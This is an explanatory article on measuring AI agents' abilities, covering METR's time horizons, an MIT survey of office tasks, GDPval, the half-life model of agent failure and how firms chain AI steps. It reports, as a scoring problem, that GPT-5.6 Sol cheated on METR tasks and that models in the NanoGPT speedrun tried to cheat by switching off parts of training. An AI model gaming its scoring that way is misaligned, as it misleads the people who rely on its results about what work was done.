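The relation between time and difficulty may also change beyond the range that METR has measured. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why it should stay nearly straight past 30 hours. If difficulty rises slowly with task length after that, a model's horizon could go from a week to a month with little improvement, but if it rises steeply, models could improve a great deal while the horizon hardly moves. This is a reason for caution about GPT-6 Astra's horizon of roughly a work week, besides the uncertainty in the figure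 itself.

### Cheating and unusable code

Evaluators have to decide how to score a model that cheats by getting the points without doing the work. For GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR examined in June 2026, this decision mattered more than any of the statistical choices above. The model's 50% horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the cheating. The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about four and a half doublings, or about a year and a half of progress at one doubling every four months.

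The range is so wide because a strong model fails few tasks, and those few failures determine where the curve falls. If the model cheats on several of the longest tasks and those attempts count as successes, almost no failures remain to limit the estimated horizon. METR did not consider these figures robust.

For someone who wants the work done, the relevant figure is the lowest one, which counts cheating as failure. It may understate what the model can do, since a model that cheated might have been able to complete the task honestly. If the model mostly cheats when it is stuck, leaving out the runs with cheating overstates its ability, because it would probably have failed many of them. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can satisfy the scoring program by any means.

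Honest solutions can also satisfy the scoring program without being good enough to use. SWE-bench is a widely used test in which AI systems repair real faults in public software projects, and a program checks whether the repaired code passes the project's tests. When maintainers reviewed repairs that had passed, they rejected about half because the code was poor or didn't follow the project's conventions.

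The bookkeeper's firm could have the same trouble. A program can check that the debits equal the credits, but an accountant might still send the accounts back because the descriptions are useless or the costs are entered under odd headings. A programmer whose code is rejected with comments may need only a few minutes to fix it, but any estimate of how much time the AI saved should include those minutes, and an automatic score leaves them out.

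### Witkin's and Marcus's objections

Witkin's main complaint is that METR's tasks are unlike real work, and he draws on differences that METR itself lists. A program can score every task, and no other agents take part. Few tasks require careful use of a limited resource, single mistakes rarely have serious consequences, and the environment mostly stays the same unless the agent changes it. Hardly any of this is true of the bookkeeper's month-end close, where she depends on colleagues and the bank records change while she works.

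METR broke these differences down into 16 "messiness" factors and used them to score the tasks that take people at least a minute. In the original results, no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks METR should have made this its headline result, because the messier tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

METR had already addressed this point in its 2025 paper. Models did worse on the messier half of the tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on both halves, with no sign of a plateau on the messier one. This is good evidence for the trend but weaker evidence for the hours. If messiness lowers every model's success by a similar amount, the doubling time stays the same, but an employer with messy work should expect much shorter horizons than the published ones. The 30% figure is out of date, because the best model in that comparison was Claude 3.7 Sonnet,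 from February 2025. Even METR's messier tasks came with a scoring program, so they are a limited test of how AI handles work with no clear finish.

Models may also have memorised some answers, which would let them succeed at long tasks without the skills that the tasks are meant to test. About a third of the tasks in HCAST have public solutions, which AI companies may have included in their training data. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 task families that METR used, and found that eleven had public solutions and another ten had public tasks with unpublished solutions. Memorisation would raise the measured horizons, but by an unknown amount, because a model hasn't necessarily memorised a solution that is public.

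METR has also compared time horizons in other fields and found rising trends there. In a comment thread at Transformer, Witkin replied that these tests can't confirm one another because they share the same faults: many use guessed human times, the tasks are similarly unrealistic, and AI companies train their models to do well on all of them. He is right that agreement between tests is weaker evidence when they share sources of error. But guessed times alone wouldn't produce a rising trend, because the same guesses apply to old and new models.

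After METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that reliability is the main weakness of current AI and that a measure requiring only 50% success gives no information about it. He also disputed the idea that Mythos had "broken" the chart by solving nearly everything in the suite, saying there was still plenty of room for improvement at success rates of 80% or 95%.

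METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is much shorter than its 50% horizon, as Marcus acknowledges. His point about what employers need is sound, but METR's task suite can't reliably measure success rates close to 99%, and the data needed to do so don't yet exist.

He also thinks that much of the recent progress is due to tools such as code interpreters and programs that check results, not to larger models. This matters little to an employer, who would buy the model and its tools together, as METR tests them, but it matters more to a forecaster. If the tools caused most of the growth, they might stop helping in work where no program can check the answer.

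### Tasks that need judgment

METR has since tested this kind of work: for the November 2026 report that introduced TH2, Kinniment and colleagues gave models tasks that are relevant to AI research but depend on judgment. In one, a model had to design a new evaluation of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, which summarises MIT Technology Review, METR's employees considered none useful, but press accounts differ on this result, so the verdict is uncertain. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

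One likely explanation is the way companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, works best when a program can check the result at once, as it often can in coding and mathematics. It may take months to see whether a research direction was a good choice, and experts may still disagree then. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist quoted in the coverage, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on open-ended tasks.

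These results support part of Witkin's and Marcus's case, since progress on tasks with automatic scoring has not carried over fully to tasks without it. They are also harder to convert into hours, because a time horizon requires a pass mark and the judges decide what counts as a useful idea. METR's staff know what evaluations they need, but researchers elsewhere might have accepted some of the designs or set a different standard.

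### Money instead of time

METR has also proposed a measure that needs no pass mark, the "expenditure horizon". According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, this is the budget at which spending on AI and spending on human labour buy the same improvement. AI is the better buy below that budget and human labour is above it. The idea comes from METR's earlier tests, where agents often did cheap, simple work faster than people but fell behind as the budget grew and the work became harder.

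METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Between May 2024 and the time of the study, the volunteers made 82 recorded improvements, which cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two.

To find the cost of human work, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and asked an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate the effort behind each improvement. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at an assumed $150 an hour. The contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work, so this measure includes the failed effort that METR's task lengths leave out. METR warns that the figure is very uncertain.

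AI models then worked on the same problem alone, starting from code that volunteers had heavily optimised by March 2026. Each run had a budget of $10,000 for computing and the AI model itself. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, since their apparent gains were random variation. GPT-5.5 sped the code up by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. At $2,500 for each 1%, people would need about $3,750 to match Claude Opus 4.8, and could achieve a speedup of about 4% with $10,000.

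The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR compares this with an estimated $250,000 for all the human effort in the project, and concludes that AI working alone has contributed very little to it. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI models' ideas could in principle go into the code, but considered most of them mere adjustments of settings. The models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish, so a measure based on improvement needs human checking too.

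Measuring in money has some advantages over measuring in time. It counts partial progress and includes the cost of running the AI, which a time horizon leaves out. But the result depends on wages. If people were paid $75 an hour, human improvements would cost half as much, and AI would lose its advantage at a smaller budget. The result also depends on where the work starts, since a 1% gain is probably much harder to find after 78 records than after five.

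The results come from a single project, and METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. It also measured only AI working alone, whereas researchers usually use AI as a tool. METR found in earlier work that people with AI sometimes did worse than people without it, although in theory a researcher who knows when to use AI should get more from the same budget than either could alone. Settling whether AI helps researchers would take a controlled experiment in which the same researchers work both with and without it.

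## Whether longer tasks are harder for AI in ordinary office work

On METR's mostly technical tasks, AI systems fail more often as the work gets longer. If a system were about as likely to succeed at a five-hour task as at a five-minute one, its time horizon would mean little, because there would be no particular length at which it began to fail. A large survey of ordinary office work has found that AI systems are nearly as likely to succeed at long tasks as at short ones.

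### Sixty thousand ratings by people who do the work

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) from the MIT FutureTech group asked experienced workers to judge AI answers to 6,648 tasks from the O*NET database. They first had GPT-4 pick out the tasks on which a language model could save a worker at least 10% of the time, which were about 63% of the tasks in the database. GPT-5 then wrote specific examples of each task, about 150 words long, with all the information needed to do it. For a bookkeeper, an example might list a month's figures for three accounts and ask for a note explaining why one is over budget.

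The answers came from 41 language models released between June 2023 and August 2025, and the researchers told the models to use no more than 700 words. The judges lived in the United States and had at least six months' experience in the occupation. Each judge confirmed that an example was realistic, rated five answers to it and estimated how long the work would take a person. The researchers didn't tell the judges that AI had written the answers. They replaced about 43% of the data they first collected because of failed attention checks, implausible times and similar problems. The final dataset had 60,845 ratings, with a median task length of 2 hours 45 minutes.

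Judges rated each answer from 1 to 9 by what a manager would think of it. An answer that scores 4 to 6 is useful after editing. A 7 is "minimally sufficient", meaning the answer meets the task's minimum requirements and the firm could use it as delivered. An 8 matches the work of an average worker, and a 9 is better. The study's main measure counts any score of 7 or more as a success, so the bookkeeper's note would pass even if an average colleague would have written a better one. The models succeeded 60% of the time. They reached at least average quality in 49.7% of cases and superior quality in 27%.

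Success varied less between occupations than one might expect. The table shows seven of the study's 22 job families. The last column gives the change in the log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) when a task takes ten times as long.

| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Change in log-odds for tenfold length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | no clear relation |
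| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 13.7 hours | −0.18 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | no clear relation |

Repair work comes out highest because the study includes only the parts that a language model can help with, such as writing up a fault. In half of the 22 families, longer tasks had clearly lower success rates. In the other half, the researchers couldn't distinguish the relation between task length and success from zero.

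### Crashing waves and rising tides

For all models and occupations together, a tenfold increase in task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.27, or about 6.6 percentage points from the average success rate of 60%. The fitted curve gives a 63% chance of success on a one-hour task and 55% on a 16-hour task. Over the same range, METR's original curve for Claude Opus 4.5 falls from 71% to 33%.

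The models did a passable job a little more than half the time at almost any task length, so a time horizon is a poor measure of their performance on these tasks. The 50% horizon calculated from the MIT curve is about 100 hours, near the upper end of the data, and the 80% horizon is under three seconds, far below the shortest tasks.

Mertens and colleagues contrast two ways in which AI could spread through work. In a "crashing wave", the curve of success rate against task length is steep, so AI nearly always succeeds at tasks well below its horizon and nearly always fails at tasks well above it. When a better model shifts the curve towards longer tasks, those just beyond the old horizon quickly go from infeasible to easy, and the people who do them get little warning. In a "rising tide", the curve is flat, and a better model raises the success rate somewhat at every length. In MIT Sloan's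 *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens compares the two to a wave that suddenly knocks over a few people on a beach and a tide that rises around everyone there.

In this study, the best available models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half in the second quarter of 2024, and on over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Their success rates rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year across tasks lasting from five minutes to 24 hours. Newer models improved on older ones by similar amounts on short and long tasks, whereas larger models beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks. If the trend continued, success rates would reach 88–97% by 2030, but the researchers treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow.

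They also report that the length of task AI can do at a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. This is faster than METR's estimates, but it is mostly a result of the flat curve, since raising the curve slightly moves the point where it crosses 60% to much longer tasks. Doubling times can therefore be misleading. For superior-quality work, the doubling time is only 1.6 months, which suggests faster progress than for minimally sufficient work, yet the failure rate falls more slowly, taking 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve compared with 2.2 to 2.8 years. Mertens and colleagues prefer to track success rates, which don't have this problem.

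### Why the slope is so much flatter than METR's

When the MIT researchers fitted their type of curve to METR's data, they got a slope of −1.08 for each tenfold increase in task length, four times as steep as in their own data. They tested several explanations for the difference. METR's suite includes tasks that take only seconds, which AI almost always gets right, but leaving out the shortest ones changed the slope only to −0.99. Inaccurate estimates of task length would flatten the MIT curve, but they could explain the whole difference only if the typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5. Combining strong and weak models can also flatten a curve, but most of the curves for individual models were no steeper than the combined one.

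They find it more convincing that the work itself is different. METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while an office task often has many acceptable ones. In the researchers' mathematical model, the slope depends on how quickly the number of interdependent steps grows with task length. One bad function can make a long program fail, whereas a long report may simply have more sections, and a weak section doesn't necessarily spoil the rest.

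The survey's design probably also explains part of the difference. Suppose the bookkeeper needs two days to explain a fall in profit, mostly because she has to get figures from four people. Once those figures are in the prompt, the AI can skip most of what made the task long, but a judge might still say it takes two days. The researchers acknowledge that their format excludes tasks that depend on opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people.

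They are less worried about the word limit. They argue that if long tasks need long answers, the limit should have hurt AI most on those tasks and made the curve steeper. They add that 84% of the answers were under 600 words, well within the limit. But a one-page answer also leaves less room for the errors that build up over a long piece of work, which would flatten the curve. The flat curve is therefore good evidence about short written answers to well-specified requests, but weaker evidence about long projects.

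The researchers kept only tasks that GPT-4 had already rated as suitable for a language model, so the 60% figure is not the share of all office work that AI can do. It also doesn't measure how much of this work firms have handed over to AI.

### Nine tests outside METR's own suite

For *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR researchers had already examined whether length matters in other domains by fitting time-horizon curves to published scores on nine existing benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems). They measured the slope as β, the drop in the log-odds of success each time a task's length doubles. They considered a horizon meaningful only above a minimum slope, and left a benchmark out of the main comparison if β was below 0.25 for more than half of the models. The MIT slope works out at about 0.08 per doubling, so the office tasks would have fallen well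 short of that minimum.

In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of about 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. On tasks that involve operating a computer or a website as a person would, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, although they grew at a similar rate. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, with its horizon doubling about every 20 months. These figures are out of date because they cover models from early 2025 and before, but they show how much horizons can differ between fields at the same time. A system that could solve a programming problem that takes people two hours might have failed at a two-minute task in the bookkeeper's accounting software.

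AI accuracy on questions about videos fell only slowly as the videos got longer. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below 50% only for videos longer than about 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a question about a long video doesn't require many more steps than a question about a short one.

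Another possible reason is that most of a long video has nothing to do with the question. METR checked this with CG-Bench, a set of 3,000 questions that marks which parts of each video are relevant. The length of the relevant parts barely affected the success rate of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. The test is still an imperfect measure of human time, because a person can skip through an hour-long video and answer in a few minutes.

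Task length can also become a weaker predictor of success as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the time experts needed to answer a question seemed to predict whether GPT-4 Turbo would get it right, but was only weakly related to whether the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro would. METR cautions that this comparison is noisy, because the test has few questions and a narrow range of lengths.

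Many of the human times were also rough. Thomas Kwa, lead author of METR's original paper, timed himself on a sample of mathematics questions and estimated programming times from his own practice for job interviews. Where METR had only a model's overall score on a test, it assumed the slope was the same as in its own suite. Any of these horizons could be far off, but the errors would have to be very large to explain a 40- to 100-fold gap.

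A claim that "AI has a time horizon of five hours" is incomplete unless it names the field of work. The figure is informative only where task length predicts success, and a figure from one field may not hold in another. Where task length is a weak predictor of success, METR suggests that a plain percentage score may be more useful.

### GDPval's one-off deliverables

The MIT survey covers a wide range of occupations, but its tasks require only short written answers. GDPval, a benchmark OpenAI introduced in September 2025, covers fewer occupations but requires finished pieces of work, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan (OpenAI, *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks*, 2025).

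To build the *GDPval* test, OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). In each sector, it looked for the five mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. An occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its O*NET tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, could be done on a computer. This gave 44 occupations.

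People with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable that a professional produced. Other experts reviewed every task at least three times. OpenAI publicly released 220 of the 1,320 tasks. Half of the public tasks take five hours or more, according to the experts' own estimates, and the longest takes 100 hours.

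To score a model, OpenAI gave experts in the occupation the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and asked them to rank the deliverables. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. The experts could sometimes guess which deliverable came from AI, because Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71% of the time.

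In the first results, experts rated the work of Claude Opus 4.1 as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest score of the seven models tested. GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, and the older GPT-4o 12.5%. Other experts then reviewed GPT-5 deliverables that had lost, and most often judged them acceptable but weaker than the human version. About 29% of the verdicts were "bad" or "catastrophic", including about 3% that were "catastrophic".

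Even a high win rate may save little time if somebody has to check the work. OpenAI estimates that a professional takes 404 minutes to do an average public task, while GPT-5 takes about four and a half. But reviewing the result takes 109 minutes, and redoing the 61% of tasks on which GPT-5 doesn't win adds 246 minutes, averaged over all tasks. The total is about 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. This is probably too pessimistic, because a professional could often repair a weak draft instead of starting again. But the estimate also leaves out the harm from a catastrophic mistake that the reviewer misses.

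On GDPval, models won most often on tasks that take people less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as tasks got longer. This differs from the MIT result, perhaps partly because the two studies define success differently. The MIT judges compared each answer with a fixed standard, while GDPval compares AI's work with that of a professional, who has probably put more care into a 20-hour deliverable than a two-hour one. AI could therefore lose more often on long tasks even if its own work were just as usable. GDPval tasks also involve files and longer documents, which give AI more opportunities to make mistakes. The published results don't show how much each reason contributes.

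GDPval, like the MIT survey, puts nearly all the necessary context in the request. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the instructions to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out what was missing. Scores can be far lower in tests where AI has to piece the context together from thousands of files. In one such test, the best model fully solved only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

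### Newer versions of GDPval

The first GDPval results are now out of date, but newer ones are hard to compare with them. OpenAI has an internal second version of the benchmark, built from longer workflows in fields such as consulting, finance and design. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 6.2 percentage points higher on this version than GPT-6 Astra. The announcement gives neither model's score, so readers can't tell how close the models are to professionals.

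Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs a separate adaptation called GDPval-AA v2. According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, a rotating panel of three AI models judges the work, and the results are converted into Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. A rating of about 1,000 corresponds to the work of human experts. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the usual Elo formula, a gap of that size means the judges would prefer GPT-6 Astra's work about 44% of the time.

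GPT-6 Astra nevertheless has the longest horizon in the table of METR results above. A model can evidently do very well on long technical tasks and still fall behind an older model on office deliverables. GPT-6 Astra may have fallen behind because it stopped too soon, since it averaged 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol. AI judges may also have different preferences from the professionals who scored the original GDPval.

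### The work that the tests leave out

In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 tasks in total. They sampled the larger benchmarks and had GPT-5 match each task to O*NET's categories of occupations and work activities. In a check of 90 examples, GPT-5's choices agreed with those of two human annotators about 90% of the time.

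The benchmark tasks are heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of US employment. Only 1.4% of the tasks involve management, although the researchers estimate that 88% of managers' work is digital. Law makes up 0.3% of the tasks and architecture and engineering 0.7%, although about 70% of the work in both fields is digital. GDPval is among the broadest of the benchmarks, but it covers less than half of the job families.

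The benchmarks cover work activities just as unevenly. Many of their tasks involve finding information or working with computers, but few involve dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. The bookkeeper's month-end close, for example, depends on answers from colleagues. Wang and colleagues think developers favour tasks that are easy to describe and to check automatically. If those tasks are also easier for AI to learn, horizons based on them will overstate the length of task AI can handle in the work the benchmarks leave out.

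The time a task takes a person depends partly on who does it, so the researchers measure difficulty by the number of distinct steps in a task, which they identify from records of what agents did. Even in software engineering, where agents do best, success rates drop sharply as the number of steps rises. In fields other than computing, business and office work, the benchmarks have hardly any tasks with more than six steps, so they offer little evidence of how AI would do on long tasks there, whether length is measured in steps or in hours.

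## Why success on single steps does not add up to a finished workflow

An agent that gets each step of a workflow right 90% of the time may still finish few workflows. If a workflow has ten steps that must all go right, and failures are independent, the agent finishes 0.9¹⁰ of its attempts, or about 35%. To finish 80% of 100-step workflows, it would have to get each step right about 99.8% of the time (the hundredth root of 0.8). At 99% per step, an excellent score on a test of single steps, it would finish only 37% of them. The bookkeeper's month-end close probably has several hundred steps, if each is as small as typing in an account code.

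An average step score is even less informative when some steps are much harder than others. Nine steps at 98% and one at 18% also average 90%, but an agent would finish only 15% of such workflows. In *How AI is reshaping workflows and redefining jobs*, Burnham quotes MIT researcher Peyman Shahidi as saying that a single very hard task can "undermine the entire operation".

### When one failure affects the next

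The steps in real workflows are rarely independent, partly because agents can notice and repair their own errors. Suppose an agent gets 90% of steps right on the first try and fixes half of its mistakes. Its success rate per step rises to 95%, and it finishes 60% of ten-step workflows. If it fixes nine in ten of its mistakes, it finishes 90% of them. A mistake can also make later mistakes more likely. If the agent starts the month from the wrong opening balance, every comparison with the bank's records will be off, and it may change entries that were right.

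Failures can also cluster in the same attempts. If the warehouse sends its stock count in an unfamiliar format one month in ten, the agent might get all ten steps wrong that month and every step right in the other nine. It would then succeed 90% of the time both at each step and at the whole workflow. At the other extreme, it might get exactly one step wrong every month, a different one each time over ten months, and so score 90% on each step without ever completing the workflow correctly. A score of 90% on each of ten steps is therefore compatible with any success rate from 0% to 90% for the whole workflow, and the 35% figure assumes that failures are independent.

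### A half-life for AI agents

Nobody has counted the steps in most tasks, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, supposed that an agent has the same small chance of failing in every minute of a task, where a minute means the work a person would do in that time. If q is the chance of getting through one such minute, the chance of getting through t of them is qᵗ. At the 50% horizon, T50, this chance is one half, so q must equal 2^(−1/T50). Putting that value back into qᵗ gives the chance of finishing a task of length t:

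S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

T50 works like a radioactive half-life, since each additional T50 of work halves the chance of success. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do a day's work can't complete a two-day task simply by working a second day. If it has a 50% chance of completing one day's work, it has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The result doesn't depend on how the task is divided, because six ten-minute steps carry the same total risk as sixty one-minute steps.

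The horizon for any other success rate p comes from setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t:

t = T50 × log₂(1/p)

For an 80% success rate, log₂(1.25) is 0.32, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. The table gives Ord's approximate figures for higher success rates. The last column is his estimate of how long after the 50% horizon each of the others would reach a given length, if all of them doubled every seven months.

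| Success rate | Horizon as a share of T50 | Delay behind T50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1/3 | 1 year |
| 90% | 1/7 | 2 years |
| 99% | 1/70 | 4 years |
| 99.9% | 1/700 | 6 years |

With a doubling time of four months, the delay for 99% would be about two years instead of four.

The evidence available in 2025 fitted the half-life model fairly well. Under the model, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet it was a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. He also estimated that the model's curve matched METR's results about as well as METR's own curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many steps that must all succeed, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from mistakes.

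People did not fit the pattern as well. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight times as long, so a constant failure rate would predict success on only about 0.4% of 12-hour tasks, but people succeeded on more than 20%. (Ord's paper gives the prediction as about 6%, which is the formula's result for six hours.) Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes, but also that the result could come from combining results from people of different ability.

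### The test on Claude Opus 4.5

Claude Opus 4.5 fits the half-life model much less well. Its 50% horizon on METR's original suite was 289 minutes, from which the half-life formula predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's figure was 27 minutes. The table compares the formula with the curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.5's results.

| Task length for a person | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
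|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 87% | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

A single constant failure rate makes the agent look too reliable on short tasks and too unreliable on long ones.

Some of the gap may come from the way METR fits its curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes an experiment on the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, which occasionally fails very easy tasks. These few failures flattened the whole curve. METR changed the data so that the model succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, then refitted the curve. The model's 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve its record.

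METR also tried other reasonable curves on recent models, which raised the 80% horizon by up to 100% and lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. If both extremes applied to Claude Opus 4.5, its 80% horizon would be 54 minutes and the half-life formula would predict about 60 minutes, so the gap would almost disappear. This is the most favourable case for the formula, and smaller corrections would leave a clear gap.

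### Falling failure rates or a mixture of tasks

Hamilton (2026) tested Ord's idea with a more flexible model from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. It uses the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^κ)

Here λ sets the time scale and κ determines whether the failure rate changes as the task goes on. If κ is 1, the rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the rate falls with time, and if it is above 1, the rate rises. Hamilton estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for the leading AI models and about 0.37 for people. By these estimates, both models and people become less likely to fail the further they get, but the effect is stronger for people.

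This persuaded Ord to give up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* in February 2026. He was impressed that κ was below 1 for every model. But the new curve doesn't fully explain Claude Opus 4.5's results either. A κ of 0.6, which Ord considers typical of AI agents, would give it an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, and matching the reported 27 minutes would require a κ of about 0.48. Ord had expected the model's κ to be closer to the human value and was puzzled that the estimate was similar to those of other agents. He suspects that the data for any one model are too noisy.

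It is also unclear whether Hamilton's Weibull curve or METR's curve is better, since each fitted better for seven of the models Hamilton compared. The two give similar horizons for success rates between 20% and 80%, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is about a twentieth as long as that of METR's type of curve. He calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and they matter for any workflow with many steps and no checks.

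A further objection is that these curves can't show how the failure rate changes within a task. According to Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the failure rate on each task stays constant. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on 30% of tasks and ten hours on the other 70%, with the same mix at every length. It then succeeds on about 80% of tasks that take people 27 minutes and about 50% of those that take 289 minutes, which matches the figures for Claude Opus 4.5. On long tasks, almost all its successes are on the easy ones, so the combined curve falls slowly. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

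The gap between 93 and 27 minutes is therefore evidence against all tasks having the same failure rate, but not against each task having a constant rate. If the kitchen-equipment firm's work is a mixture like this, the firm could find out which kinds of task have the long half-life and hand only those to the AI.

Repeated attempts at the same task provide some of the missing evidence. If each task has a constant failure rate, succeeding four times in a row is as hard as succeeding once at a task four times as long, so the horizon for four successes in a row should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. In work by Merlet Echavarría that Zhao cites, it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Repeated attempts at a task have the same outcome more often than even a mixture of constant rates would imply.

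Zhao's own analysis of METR's data found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For all five of the strongest models in METR's original data, the risk of failure seemed to grow faster than task length. In the newer data this held for three of the five strong models that allowed the most careful comparison, which used only attempts launched at different times. It held for none of the ten strongest when Zhao used only the tasks that people had actually timed. The analysis also assumes the same mix of easy and hard tasks at every length. (Zhao states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and coding, and that the author checked the results.)

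A rising estimate could mean either that errors build up as an agent works or that longer tasks contain problems that are harder for AI than the extra human time suggests. METR's data can't distinguish between these explanations because they include no task at two different lengths. An experiment could do so by having agents attempt the first quarter, the first half and the whole of the same task several times. Planting errors in some attempts would show whether the agents recover.

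### Chains of steps with one check at the end

A firm can also divide a workflow between AI and people, instead of having an agent do all of it alone, and add checks wherever they are worth the time. Demirer and colleagues model how a firm would make these choices when the steps come in a fixed order and must all be completed.

A worker can handle each step in one of three ways. She can do it by hand, which takes a known amount of time. She can give it to AI and check the result, repeating until it is right. Or she can make it part of an AI chain, in which AI passes its output from one step directly to the next and she checks only the end product. If the check fails, the whole chain runs again.

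The cost of a chain is the worker's time per attempt, t, multiplied by the average number of attempts. If AI succeeds at the individual steps with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on up to qₙ, and failures are independent, that cost is:

average time = t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

For a single step with its own check, the formula is t/q. In this model, adding a step to a chain requires no extra check, but it lowers the chance that the whole chain succeeds, so the worker has to check more failed attempts. Taking a step out of the chain also adds work, because someone must do it by hand or check it separately. A firm may therefore leave a step to AI even if that step, taken alone, would be cheaper for a person to do.

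The order of steps therefore matters. In an example from the paper, every step takes five minutes by hand (the unit doesn't matter) and one minute to manage with AI. AI always succeeds at half the steps and at the rest only 10% of the time. Suppose there are ten steps, with easy and hard ones alternating. The worker checks each easy step separately and does the hard ones by hand, which takes 30 minutes. If the same five easy steps all come first, AI can do them in one chain with one check, and the total falls to 26 minutes.

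Demirer and colleagues compare lecturing with tutoring. A lecturer can have AI do the background research, find examples and draft the slides in one run. A tutor needs the same kinds of material but has to keep stopping to see what the student has understood, so AI can't do all the steps in one run.

In this model, steady improvement in AI can also produce sudden changes in how firms use it. One of the paper's examples has two steps, the first difficult for AI and the second easy. As AI quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, the cost of the work falls gradually from 18 to about 12.5 units. Above 0.77 it becomes cheaper to chain the two steps, and by 0.9 the cost is down to about 4. Part of this saving comes from giving both steps to a single, less skilled worker, so the firm must be able to redraw jobs to get all of it. A forecast extrapolated from the gradual fall would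 miss the steeper drop above 0.77.

### Evidence that AI use comes in runs

To test the model, Demirer and colleagues treated each of about 18,000 O*NET tasks, in 872 occupations, as a step. They counted the 2,347 tasks for which Anthropic's index had usable records of conversations with Claude as done by AI, and the rest as done by hand. They took the order of the steps from the GPT-generated sequences.

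People tended to use AI for steps that were next to each other. Unbroken runs of these steps had an average length of 1.45, and each occupation had 2.1 runs on average. The researchers shuffled the order of tasks within occupations 1,000 times, and the real runs were clearly longer and fewer than those in the shuffled data. But they were still short, since an average of 1.45 means that more than half were single steps.

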